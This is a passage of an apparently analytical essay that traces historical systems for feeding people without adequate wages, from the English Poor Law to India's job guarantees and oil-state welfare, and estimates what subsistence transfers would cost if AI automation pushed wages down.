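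Wrigley and Smith (2019), however, found in *Malthus and the Poor Law* that marriage patterns in counties where Speenhamland allowances were common did not differ from those in other counties in the way Malthus had predicted. They used the 1851 census, the first to record age, sex and marital status together. Boyer measured births rather than marriages, so both results could be correct if allowances led married couples to have more children. But Boyer had no data on women's ages, and some of the difference in births he found could be due to some parishes having more young wives.

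### Why farmers liked the system

The largest farmers paid much of the poor rate, but they also usually controlled how the parish spent it because votes in parish meetings depended on property. Boyer argues that these farmers used relief to keep workers nearby between harvests.

Grain farms needed many hands in summer and few in winter. Suppose a farmer needs ten men at harvest but only six during 20 weeks of winter. Keeping the other four on at 8 shillings a week would cost him £32. If he lays them off and the parish pays them the same amount, the cost is still £32, but everyone who pays the poor rate shares it. If shopkeepers, craftsmen and family farms that hire nobody pay half the tax, employers pay only £16, and the men are still in the village for the harvest.

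Boyer concludes in *Politics and Welfare* that some of the increase in relief spending was a subsidy to farmers rather than a gift to laborers. His evidence is that relief was highest in the grain-growing southeast, and that fewer able-bodied men received it in livestock areas, where farmers needed about the same number of workers all year.

Clark and Page object that towns followed the same regional pattern. Around 1830, the most urban parishes spent £0.78 per person in the southeast and £0.25 in the north, and grain farmers cannot explain that difference. Attitudes to poverty may also have varied by region. Boyer's explanation works better for the winter relief of farm workers than for the system as a whole.

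Where this explanation applies, farmers supported idle men because they would need them again in a few months. A farmer whose machines could bring in the harvest would not have had that reason to support them.

### The workhouse test

Farm laborers across southern England rioted in 1830–31, and the government appointed a royal commission on the poor laws soon afterward. The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 followed the commission's report. The act grouped parishes into unions run by elected guardians and local magistrates, and it set up a central commission to oversee them.

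People kept their right to relief, but an able-bodied person was now supposed to enter a workhouse to receive it. The reformers wanted life on relief to be less attractive than life on the lowest wages, a principle called less eligibility. Darwen (2026) explains in *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law* that the workhouse was meant to test whether applicants were destitute. Inmates fit enough to work had to do so, and Victorian workhouses became known for tasks such as breaking stones and picking old rope apart.

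In 1842, relief in a workhouse cost 63 percent more per person than relief at home. The reformers still expected to save money because most people would rather manage without help than enter one.

In 1841 about 85 percent of paupers still received relief outside the workhouse, many of them old or ill. Historians disagree about how strictly the unions treated able-bodied men, because some guardians may have kept paying the unemployed by recording them as sick. The industrial north, where relief helped handloom weavers and laid-off factory workers, resisted the new system for years.

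Real relief spending per person still fell by 43 percent between 1831 and 1841. Parishes that had spent little before 1834 hardly changed their spending, while the more generous ones cut their payments by more than a third.

Much of the harm from these cuts seems to have fallen on young children. Green, Mesevage and colleagues estimate in *The New Poor Law and the health of the population* that a 10 percent cut in relief raised deaths in early childhood by 1.5 to 2 percent. Over the whole reform, that implies 8 to 10 percent more deaths at ages one to four in rural areas, and a fall of 2 to 4 percent in life expectancy at birth. According to King's College London's summary of the study (2025), the end of family allowances was a key factor. Melander and Miotto (2022) find in *Welfare Cuts and Crime* that crime also rose more where the cuts were deeper.

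These deaths could have occurred even if farmers raised wages after the reform, as Clark and Page suggest. Higher wages go to all workers regardless of family size, but the old allowances had gone to large families. Laborers as a group could therefore have kept most of their income while families with many children lost a lot.

### Ireland in the 1840s

Ireland had no national poor law until 1838. That year's law copied the English workhouse but gave nobody a legal right to relief, and at first it allowed no help outside the workhouse. The workhouses had room for about 100,000 people in a country of more than 8 million.

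Each Irish Poor Law union had to raise its own money from a tax on local property. This works fairly well when a few families in each place need help. But when blight ruined most of the potato crop in 1846, the unions with the most hungry people were also the ones where landlords and farmers could no longer pay the tax.

The British government first provided public works and then soup kitchens, which fed about 3 million people a day in July 1847. It closed the kitchens within a few months and left relief to the Poor Law unions, which could now help people outside the workhouse. But Parliament denied relief to anyone who held more than a quarter of an acre of land, a condition known as the Gregory clause after the member who proposed it.

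A family with half an acre and no potatoes had to give up most of its land or go without relief. Landlords paid the poor rate on the smallest holdings, so they had an incentive to evict such families to reduce their tax. About a million people died in the famine.

The loss of the potato crop was a far greater shock than a bad English harvest, and Ireland was much poorer, so the difference in deaths cannot be attributed to the two laws alone. A Berkshire laborer in 1795 could keep his job and his garden while the parish supplemented his income, but an Irish smallholder often had to surrender land to get relief, even though that land might have fed his family after the blight. Those who gave up their land and survived had only their labor to sell.

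## What other institutions fed people without adequate earnings, and why did anyone pay for them?

The English Poor Law was one of many arrangements for feeding people whose earnings could not buy enough food. These arrangements differed in whom they covered, who paid, and why. The payers' reasons matter most for an economy run by machines, because some of those reasons depended on needing the recipients' work.

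### Free grain in ancient Rome

In 123 BC the politician Gaius Gracchus persuaded a popular assembly to have the state sell grain to citizens in Rome at a fixed low price. From 58 BC the grain was free. About 320,000 men were receiving it by 46 BC, when Julius Caesar cut the list to 150,000. Under Augustus the number settled at around 200,000, in a city of perhaps a million people.

Each man on the list got about 33 kg of wheat a month. That is more than twice the grain in Allen's bare-bones basket for one person, but he still had to earn money for rent, fuel and other food. He qualified as a male citizen living in Rome, whether or not he was poor. Women, slaves and foreigners got nothing in their own right.

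Farmers in Sicily, North Africa and Egypt supplied much of Rome's free grain as tax or rent. They might go hungry too, but they lived far from the emperor, while a crowd in Rome could reach him. During a shortage in AD 51, people in the Forum pelted Claudius with crusts of bread. According to the biographer Suetonius, Augustus considered abolishing the free grain because he thought it harmed farming, but kept it because he expected some later politician to bring it back to win popularity.

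Rome distributed grain, and later bread, for centuries, but the distributions depended on its control of the provinces. In the fourth century Egypt's grain went to the new capital at Constantinople, and in 439 the Vandals captured Carthage, the port that shipped North Africa's grain.

### China's state granaries

Officials of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, bought grain after the harvest, when it was cheap, and sold or lent it in spring, when it was expensive. Nearly every county had a granary for this purpose. Pierre-Étienne Will and R. Bin Wong describe the system in *Nourish the People* (1991). In the late eighteenth century the granaries held at least three billion litres of grain, or roughly ten litres per person. This would feed the population for only two or three weeks, so the granaries could rescue a province but not the whole empire.

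When drought struck the region around Beijing in 1743–44, officials went from village to village and classed households by need. Adults who qualified got about half a litre of grain a day, and children got half as much. The relief reached more than 1.5 million people, and most of the grain came from outside the drought area.

Landowners paid for the granaries through the land tax, and rich families donated grain in return for academic titles. The emperors maintained the granaries because Confucian teaching made it a ruler's duty to feed the people, because hunger could lead to rebellion, and because a farmer who died or fled paid no land tax. Relief officials also lent seed and urged refugees to go home in time for planting.

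Stored grain rots unless someone keeps replacing it, and some officials reported stocks that did not exist. Rebellions from the 1790s onward drained the treasury, and the reserves shrank. When drought came to northern China in 1876–79, many granaries were nearly empty, and around ten million people died.

### Relief works in India

After a famine in 1876–78 killed more than five million people in India, the British government drew up the Famine Codes, which required officials to offer work, such as digging ponds or breaking stone, to anyone who came. The wage rose and fell with the price of grain, and people who couldn't work got free food. Indian taxpayers paid for this relief. Hard work at a bare subsistence wage served as a test of need, much as the workhouse did in England.

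In the famine of 1900, relief under British India's famine codes reached about six million people at its peak. At least a million still died, partly because help often came late and relief wages were very low. The codes also took effect only when officials declared a famine, which Bengal's governor refused to do in 1943.

Relief works were more successful in the Indian state of Maharashtra during the drought of 1970–73. At the worst point, the state's cereal harvest was less than half its normal size. The government hired nearly five million of the state's roughly 50 million people and paid them in cash. Traders brought in grain because laborers could now buy it. The economist Jean Drèze finds that all classes cut their consumption by similar amounts, so the shortage did not fall entirely on the poorest. Demographers have since found that deaths rose, but Maharashtra avoided a disaster like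 Bengal's.

Laborers marched, went on strike and surrounded officials to demand more work sites. Maharashtra then made such work a legal right in 1977, funded partly by a tax on urban workers. Many rural landowners supported the law because it gave laborers a reason to stay in the village until the farm season, and because the projects included irrigation and roads that raised the value of their land.

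### The rural job guarantee after July 2026

India extended the idea to the whole country in 2005 with the Mahatma Gandhi National Rural Employment Guarantee Act. Every rural household could demand 100 days of unskilled work a year, and the central government paid all the wages. The Pioneer's *Average MGNREGS workdays fell to 43 in FY26, lowest in decade* (2026) reports that households received an average of between 38 and 52 days a year from 2008–09 onward, and 43 in 2025–26. Some households may not have wanted the full 100 days.

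A new law replaced MGNREGA, India's rural job guarantee, on July 1, 2026. It raises the guarantee to 125 days of work, but The News Minute's *What changes as VB-G RAM G replaces MGNREGA* calls the funding the bigger change. Most states must now pay 40 percent of the cost, and at least three have formally objected.

The central government also sets each state's allocation in advance, and a state that spends more must cover the excess itself, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Viksit Bharat–Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)*. As before, a state owes an unemployment allowance to anyone who asks for work and does not get it within 15 days. Under the old law, a state could avoid paying this allowance by providing work at the central government's expense. Now a state that has used up its allocation pays the full cost of either the work or the allowance, which gives it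 a reason to discourage people from applying. The guarantee covers only the rural areas that the central government names, according to the bill text quoted by South First.

The law requires a pause in public works of up to 60 days a year during sowing and harvesting. The government's explanation of the law, Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat* (2025), lists assured labor and the "prevention of wage inflation" among the benefits to farmers. In the village experiment by Breza and colleagues, a shortage of workers raised wages only in the busier months, so farmers can benefit from a pause at those times. Arvind Mayaram, a former finance secretary, argues in *The Bargaining Power Rural India Is Losing* (2026) that the narrower guarantee weakens laborers' position after a decade in which real rural wages hardly grew.

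The early results are poor. Work under the scheme fell by 50 percent in July. Officials quoted by Moneycontrol Hindi (2026) blamed this partly on the sowing pause and delays in the changeover. According to IANS's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026), the scheme had provided 317 million days of work and listed 108.8 million active workers by September 24, which works out to about three days each in nearly three months.

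### Neighbors, relatives and common land

Most poor people in history had no state program to turn to. In *The Moral Economy of the Peasant* (1976), the political scientist James Scott argued that villagers in Southeast Asia believed everyone had a right to subsistence. They expected neighbors to share food and landlords to reduce rents after a bad harvest.

Scott argued that peasants cared more about surviving the worst year than about their average income. Suppose a family needs 3 bags of rice a year, and its land yields 10 in a good year and 5 in a bad one. A landlord who takes 40 percent leaves the family 6 bags in a good year and 3 in a bad one. A fixed rent of 2.5 bags leaves 7.5 or 2.5. The fixed rent takes less on average, but in a bad year the family starves. Scott thought fixed colonial taxes and rents helped cause the peasant revolts of the 1930s in Burma and Vietnam.

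Samuel Popkin objected in *The Rational Peasant* (1979) that Scott had made villages look kinder than they were. In the Vietnamese villages he studied, leading families often used common land and funds for themselves, and newcomers had few rights. People mostly helped those they thought would help them later. If Popkin is right, someone whose work had permanently lost its value might go without help because they could never return it.

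In a 1994 study of sharing in three villages in southern India, the economist Robert Townsend found that a household's consumption depended much more on how the whole village was doing than on its own income that year. One family's illness or unemployment therefore did little damage to its diet, though in one of the villages the landless had less protection than their neighbors. Sharing cannot help much when everyone loses income at once, as in a drought, and as might happen if machines took over all kinds of work.

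In England, some of the rural poor could keep a cow on common pasture, gather firewood and glean grain left in the fields after the harvest. Jane Humphries (1990) calculates that a cow could bring in nearly half of a farm laborer's annual earnings. Women and children did most of this work, which gave their families an income to fall back on. The burden fell on landowners, who had to tolerate other people's use of the land.

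In 1788 an English court ruled that there was no general legal right to glean, though many villages went on allowing it. Acts of Parliament enclosed about a fifth of England as private fields, mostly between 1750 and 1850. Families who could prove a right to the commons usually got some land or money in return, but those who had used the commons only by custom often got nothing. Humphries argues that losing the commons made families much more dependent on the man's wage. Leigh Shaw-Taylor has since found that few laborers in the southern and eastern parishes he studied had kept cows even before enclosure, so the loss may have affected fewer families than she supposed.

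### Pensions for people who never paid in

A contributory pension returns money that a worker or employer has paid in. Taxpayers fund non-contributory pensions, which also reach people who never earned enough to save. Britain introduced one in 1909 for people with low incomes aged 70 and over. It paid up to 5 shillings a week, and around half a million people claimed it in the first year.

South Africa created a pension of this kind in 1928 but excluded the black majority until 1944, and then paid them much less than it paid whites. The amounts became equal only in 1993, as white minority rule was ending. Anne Case and Angus Deaton found that by then the pension was about twice the median income per person in African households. Roughly four-fifths of Africans who were old enough received it. Around four million South Africans receive it today.

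The money also feeds people who live with pensioners. In 1993 over a quarter of black children under five lived with someone who received a pension. Esther Duflo found that girls were considerably better nourished if a woman in their household was old enough for the pension. A man's pension had no similar effect. Poor families without an old person at home got nothing, which is the main weakness of relying on pensions to reach the hungry.

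Researchers have disagreed about whether the pension leads younger relatives to work less. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared households surveyed in 1993 and found that working-age men worked less if they lived with a pensioner. The survey missed relatives who had moved away for a job. When Cally Ardington and colleagues followed families over time and counted these migrants, they found that a pension made younger adults more likely to work. The pension seems to have paid for their travel and allowed grandparents to look after the children.

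### The payers' motives

| Institution | Main reasons for paying | Did payers expect to need the recipients' work later? |
|---|---|---|
| Roman grain | Fear of crowds, popularity | It did not matter |
| Qing granaries | Taxes, fear of revolt, duty | Yes, at the next planting |
| Famine Codes | Taxes, order, duty | Yes, when the rains returned |
| Maharashtra's relief works | Votes, protest, farm labor | Yes, when the rains returned |
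| India's job guarantee | Votes, farm labor | Yes, every farm season |
| Village sharing | Kinship, favors returned | Usually |
| Common land and gleaning | Custom, cheap farm labor | Yes, they were already working |
| Old-age pensions | Votes, kinship, duty | No |

Most of the institutions that fed healthy adults did so through a bad season or year. The payers could expect them to go back to growing food and paying taxes. Boyer's English farmers, who used the parish to keep laborers nearby over the winter, had the same expectation. This reason for paying would disappear if machines permanently did the work for less.

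Governments have also fed people because they needed soldiers. During the Boer War of 1899–1902, the British army turned away many volunteers as physically unfit. The official inquiry that followed recommended feeding poor schoolchildren, and from 1906 local authorities could use taxes to do so. A government that relied on drones instead of soldiers would have less reason to be concerned about children's health.

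Governments that fear unrest have a reason to feed people whatever their work is worth. But they favor people who can threaten them, such as the citizens of Rome, over those who can't, such as Egyptian farmers. Buying peace may also take a lot of money. *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence* (Cordella and Onder, 2020) concludes that handing out a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, whereas a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best.

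Religious and family obligations depend least on the giver getting something back. Islam requires Muslims with enough property to give part of it, usually 2.5 percent, each year to the poor and certain others. The Hebrew Bible requires farmers to leave some of their crop for the poor and the foreigner. Such duties could survive full automation, but they have seldom been enough by themselves. The Qing state, for example, built granaries even though Chinese families already had strong obligations to their relatives.

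### Does democracy prevent famine?

Sen has argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a reasonably free press. He mainly compares India, which has had no large famine since independence in 1947, with China, where tens of millions died in 1959–61. Chinese newspapers could not report the deaths, and no opposition party could use them against the government. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, so the leadership may have believed for a time that grain was plentiful.

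Famines rarely threaten more than a tenth of the population, so the victims' votes alone are not enough to decide an election. In Sen's account, newspapers and opposition parties make everyone else care. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess (2002) found evidence of this in Indian states between 1958 and 1992. When harvests failed, state governments handed out more food where more people read newspapers.

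Critics of Sen's claim that democracies prevent famine point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people died of hunger under elected governments. Defenders can answer that these famines were small or the democracies weak, but if they rule out every counterexample this way, we learn little from the claim. Alex de Waal argues that elections prevent famine only where people believe a government must never allow it. Indians came to believe this after a long campaign against British rule in which famine was a central grievance.

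Sen has stressed that democracy does much less about ordinary hunger than about famine. He and Drèze calculated in 1989 that, because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, as many extra people died in India every eight years or so as in China's entire famine. This is a worrying precedent for a slow fall in wages, because pay that drops by a few percent a year might not produce the photographs or the deadline for government action that a famine does. But full automation would affect most voters directly, so they would know about it without press coverage.

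### Support for people whose work will not be needed again

Old people are the largest group that societies support without expecting further work. English parishes were already paying weekly pensions to the elderly in the seventeenth century. Taxpayers have some self-interest in paying, since most expect to grow old and many would otherwise have to support their own parents. If machines did all the work, their owners would pay most of the taxes, and few of those owners would expect to end up with nothing.

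Votes cannot fully explain these pensions. Most of the first British pensioners were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. Black South Africans had almost no political power when they gained the pension in 1944. But their pensions stayed far below those of whites for almost 50 years. A lack of votes therefore seems to have affected the size of the pension more than whether the government paid one.

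Disabled people have also won support that does not depend on their work. In the United States, Supplemental Security Income pays about seven million disabled or elderly people who have little money, including some who have never worked. The maximum payment in 2025 was $967 a month, or about $32 a day, which is far above subsistence in the strict sense. People can lose the benefit if they have more than $2,000 in savings, a limit that Congress has not raised since 1989.

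American schools once turned away about a million disabled children. After parents sued, a 1975 law gave every disabled child the right to a free public education, regardless of what work the child could do as an adult. The children had no bargaining power, but their parents could vote, hire lawyers and speak to reporters. If everyone without property lost influence at the same time, they might have fewer such allies.

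Nazi Germany regarded disabled people as useless and murdered at least 200,000 of them, after years of propaganda about what they cost the taxpayer. Public protest, notably from the Catholic bishop of Münster, helped persuade Hitler to halt the gassings of patients in August 1941, but doctors and nurses went on killing patients by starvation and drugs.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982, whether or not they are old, disabled or poor. The money comes from a fund in which the state saves part of its oil income. Nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year qualifies, including children, and more than 600,000 people receive the payment. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend had not reduced overall employment, although more people worked part-time.

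The dividend is far too small to live on. In 2025 it was $1,000, or $2.74 a day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line. It is popular, but the state can still cut it. In 2016 the governor reduced it by about half to save money, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that it must compete with other spending in the annual budget.

### Would rulers who need nobody's work still feed people?

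*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can threaten a government's hold on power through elections or revolt. AGI would remove the first reason. A government that taxed AI companies instead of wages would get no financial return from schools, roads or a safety net for workers.

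Drago and Laine use teachers as an example. Many parents would still want a human to teach their children, but that demand would not keep teachers employed if the state no longer had a reason to fund schools and parents had no wages to pay fees. Drago and Laine also doubt that one country could easily solve the problem by taxing AI companies to give everyone an income, because it might fall behind rivals that spent the same money on more AI.

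*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that people could lose their influence without anyone deciding to take it away. It distinguishes deliberate control, such as voting, from the influence people have because institutions cannot run without them. A government needs clerks to carry out its policies, for example, and it needs police and soldiers, who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd. As AI takes over these jobs, people may keep their votes but have less power to make governments respect them.

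In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live well on investments or public payments but have little say in how the economy develops. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. The milder outcome could turn into the severe one, since people with little say could not easily defend their payments.

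*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled while governments still depended on human workers, people would have more time to secure legal claims to an income.

### What oil states have done for their citizens

Both works compare the future with rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their people. The comparison is useful because some of these governments have needed very little from their citizens for decades.

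Resource-rich autocracies have varied widely in how well they provided for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and autocrats had ruled both since the 1970s. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) reports that child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor while the president's circle kept the money.

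Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the kind of opposition rulers faced. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers were fighting a left-wing rebellion that aimed to overthrow them. Welfare was a way to win over the rebels' possible supporters, and oil revenue paid for it without higher taxes. Across many countries, oil states that faced an organized movement of this kind had secondary school enrollment 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than oil states that did not. Eibl and Hertog argue that brief protests are unlikely to have this effect, as are separatist revolts, which rulers usually treat as a military problem.

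This gives some hope to people without economic leverage, but Drago and Laine expect it to fail once AI is advanced enough. A government with AI surveillance could find an opposition movement before it grew, and armed drones could defeat an uprising. They add that a ruler who grants benefits out of fear can take them back once the fear passes. Eibl and Hertog think this would be hard, because benefits tend to last and trying to remove them gives the opposition a cause. But their evidence comes from rulers who still needed human soldiers and police.

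Researchers also dispute whether oil generally makes governments worse. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that many hundreds of books and articles have linked oil to autocracy, weak institutions, civil conflict and slow growth. Much of the research also finds worse health and schooling in countries with more resource income. Eibl and Hertog point out that most of these studies compare countries with the same GDP per person. Since oil itself raises GDP, this means comparing a poor country that struck oil with countries that became rich in other ways. A few studies that avoid this problem find that resources improve health and education.

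Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that oil keeps autocrats in power. In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Andersen and Ross reanalyzed the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. They think this is because foreign companies took most of the oil profits until governments seized control in the 1970s.

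If they are right, AI's effect on politics may depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the AI systems would resemble an oil state after 1980. One that had to tax powerful private companies would have less money of its own, but it might come to depend on those companies instead of its voters.

The Gulf monarchies are a different kind of counterexample. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, and they do most of the work. Citizens receive free health care and education, and most of those with jobs work for the state. Qatar needs the foreigners' labor far more, yet it treats citizens much better. Legal membership can evidently matter more than economic usefulness, but this doesn't help people who lack it.

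Norway shows that a democracy can share a resource fairly. Its oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. They call Norway hard to imitate because it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. Many countries that will have to deal with AGI already have both, so Norway's example is more relevant to them than to a poor country that has just found oil. But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, so the state still needs its taxpayers.

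Kuwait is a closer test because oil has supplied about 90% of its government's revenue. Its citizens pay no income tax, and they elected a parliament that often pressed for higher benefits and public salaries. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. The state kept paying benefits, but citizens no longer had an elected body to defend those benefits.

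## How soon might support be needed, and who could pay for it?

Average pay in rich countries is far above subsistence. In November 2026, employees of American private firms earned an average of $38.10 an hour and worked 34.4 hours a week, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which compiles official figures. That averages $187 a day over the whole year, about 60 times the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day.

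Real wages fell slightly over the year. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that hourly pay rose by 3 percent while prices rose by 3.7 percent. At that rate, average real pay would take about 600 years to fall to $3 a day.

Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labor force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. One economist Rainey quotes thinks that almost everyone who wants a job has one. These figures do not show how much AI has affected pay or hiring.

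They are also weak evidence about the more distant future. In some of Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages rise for years and then collapse. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within the next 20 years.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, models the American economy up to 2030. In the model, AI can automate or assist with tasks in cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office jobs. It does not directly affect other work, such as construction. People who lose cognitive jobs must look for new work, mostly in other occupations, and this takes time.

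The paper compares three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is:

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive pay, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other pay, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
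| Total labor income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labor's share of income falls by a quarter, but GDP is about a third larger than it would have been without AI, so total labor income is almost the same. The average wage is nearly 10 percent higher, but fewer people earn it because overall unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. Capital income is 81 percent higher, so the owners of capital receive nearly all the gains.

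Workers as a group roughly break even, but many lose a lot. Cognitive occupations together earn 31 percent less than they would have without AI, and other occupations together gain nearly as much as cognitive occupations lose.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about what they expected from AI, and the median answers implied an economy close to the substantial scenario.

Even in the extreme scenario, average pay stays far above subsistence. But this result assumes that robotics does not progress rapidly and that displaced office workers can move into manual work that has become scarce and well paid. If robots could do that work too, much of the 34 percent gain would probably disappear.

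The model also assumes that investors respond fairly strongly to higher returns. If they respond only a third as strongly, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9.2 percent below what it would have been without AI, instead of 9.7 percent above. The wage also falls slightly in absolute terms. Korinek and Suh's model has the same race between automation and investment.

### Would more automation raise average pay?

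Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that automation that lowers labor's share of income would still raise wages, at least for now, because output would grow by enough to outweigh the smaller share. They estimate that labor's share is above the level that would maximize wages in all twelve rich countries they studied. In the United States, they estimate, a 1 percent fall in the share would raise the average wage by about 2.4 percent.

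This estimate is less reliable than it looks because it depends on the units used to measure capital. Its formula uses the logarithm of US capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead would change the logarithm a great deal and could reverse the result.

The conclusion also applies only to modest changes from today's economy. In Autor and Kausik's model, the wage is zero when labor's share is zero, so at some point further automation must lower pay. They also assume constant returns to scale, which rules out the shortage of land or energy that Barnett's argument depends on.

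A higher average would not help every worker. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* presents a model in which the wages of people whom AI can replace fall in absolute terms as AI improves, because these people have to compete with AI on price. In the same model, pay grows faster than GDP for people who help build AI and in line with GDP for everyone else.

The government in that model can tax AI builders to compensate the people who lose. If it only wants to keep those people as well off as they were before AI, the tax rate rises at first, then falls as the same amount of support becomes a smaller share of the builders' growing income. If it wants everyone to gain equally, the rate has to keep rising as AI improves.

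### Signs that pay is heading toward subsistence

In all three of the 2026 scenarios, almost all the change comes after 2027. Korinek, who now works at Anthropic, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that we will learn over the next year or two how quickly AI improves, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity. We could use those indicators to tell which scenario we are in, but none of them measures whether pay covers the cost of living.

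The most direct measure of when support is needed is how many basic necessities a day's wages can buy. Bengal's officials overlooked the fall in what wages could buy in 1943 because they were watching the harvest. A modern version would compare the pay of the worst-paid tenth of workers with local rents and the price of basic groceries. The general inflation rate is a poor substitute because it includes software and other things people can live without.

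Falling pay in office jobs alone would be less alarming than falling pay in both office and manual jobs. As long as builders and nurses earn more each year, displaced workers have better jobs to move into, even if many find the move hard. They would not have that option if pay fell in every large occupation at once.

The cost of machines would give an earlier warning, since it limits what people can earn for the same work. That limit threatens subsistence only if the cost keeps falling, so the trend over several years is more informative than the first price. Rapidly rising rents and electricity prices would also be a bad sign, since they could mean that the owners of machines were outbidding other people for scarce resources.

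Unemployment and labor's share of income are weaker signs that support is needed. The handloom weavers lost most of their income while they still had work, and labor's share can fall to almost nothing while pay rises.

### What it would cost to keep everyone alive

Giving $3 a day to each of the world's 8.2 billion people would cost about $9 trillion a year, or about 5 percent of world output, which is roughly $180 trillion in the same international dollars. Paying only the 811 million people who now live on less than $3 a day would cost at most $0.9 trillion a year, or about 0.5 percent of world output.

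The world could therefore already afford subsistence for everyone, even if nobody earned a wage, as long as output held up. But if people stopped working today, output would collapse, because machines cannot yet run the economy without them. The calculation makes sense only for a future in which machines have made human work worth so little that losing it would barely reduce output.

Rich countries would want to provide more than $3 a day. Paying that amount to every resident of the United States would cost a little over 1 percent of GDP, but Allen's figures suggest that rent for three square metres in a city would take more than half of each person's $3. The official American poverty line for a person living alone was $15,650 a year in 2025, or about $43 a day. Paying that to all 340 million residents would cost $5.3 trillion, about 17 percent of GDP.

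Larger households need less per person because they share housing and other costs. If everyone received a quarter of the poverty line for a family of four, the cost would be about 9 percent of GDP. Korinek and Juelfs, using a figure between these two, noted in 2022 that paying every American $1,000 a month would use almost all federal revenue.

These are gross costs. Some of the money would replace existing benefits, and while most people still have good incomes, the government can recover much of it by taxing them more. If wages fell below subsistence, far fewer people could pay any of it back in taxes.

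Growth would make the payments easier to afford. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 40 percent higher in 2030 than in mid-2026, so paying everyone the poverty line for a single person would take about 12 percent of GDP instead of 17.

### What it would cost to make workers whole

Keeping people out of poverty is a much lower target than preserving what workers would have earned without AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok (not Maxwell Tabarrok, cited above) estimates the cost of meeting the higher target in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026). He assumes that without AI, GDP per person would grow by 2 percent a year and labor would receive 60 percent of GDP.

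If AI raises growth to 10 percent, the economy after ten years is 2.13 times as large as it would have been. Labor then needs only 28 percent of GDP (60 ÷ 2.13) to earn the same total. If its share falls to 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of GDP makes up the difference.

He compares three views of AI's effects after ten years:

| View | Growth per year | Labor share | Transfer needed, share of GDP |
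|---|---|---|---|
| AI does little | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| AI creates new work for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| AI takes over most work | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

The transfer is small in the last case because growth is so fast. The same formula gives a much larger transfer if growth is slow. If labor's share fell to 22.9 percent while the economy grew by only 2 percent a year, workers would need a transfer of 37 percent of GDP to be as well off as before. If labor's share fell to zero, they would need 28 percent even with 10 percent growth.

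The outlook for survival is better. Ten years of 10 percent growth would make GDP per person 2.6 times as large, so paying every American an amount equal to today's poverty line for a single person would take less than 7 percent of that larger GDP.

Total labor income also doesn't show the transfers that would be needed between workers. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor as a whole loses nothing, but restoring the income of cognitive workers would take about 9 percent of GDP. That is roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare, the American programs for retired people's incomes and health care. Korinek and colleagues note that no country has made transfers this large in response to new technology, and that regions that lost jobs to Chinese imports were mostly not compensated.

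In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Alex Tabarrok (2026) replies that this is too pessimistic. Over ten years, many accountants would retire and young people would train as nurses instead, so fewer workers would need compensation. Governments have also paid out large sums before. American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of GDP in 2020, and Britain spent roughly 5 percent of GDP compensating slaveowners when it abolished slavery.

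The British example shows that a government can find the money, but the choice of who received it is discouraging. The slaveowners, who had friends in Parliament, were paid, and the people they had enslaved got nothing.

### Where the money could come from

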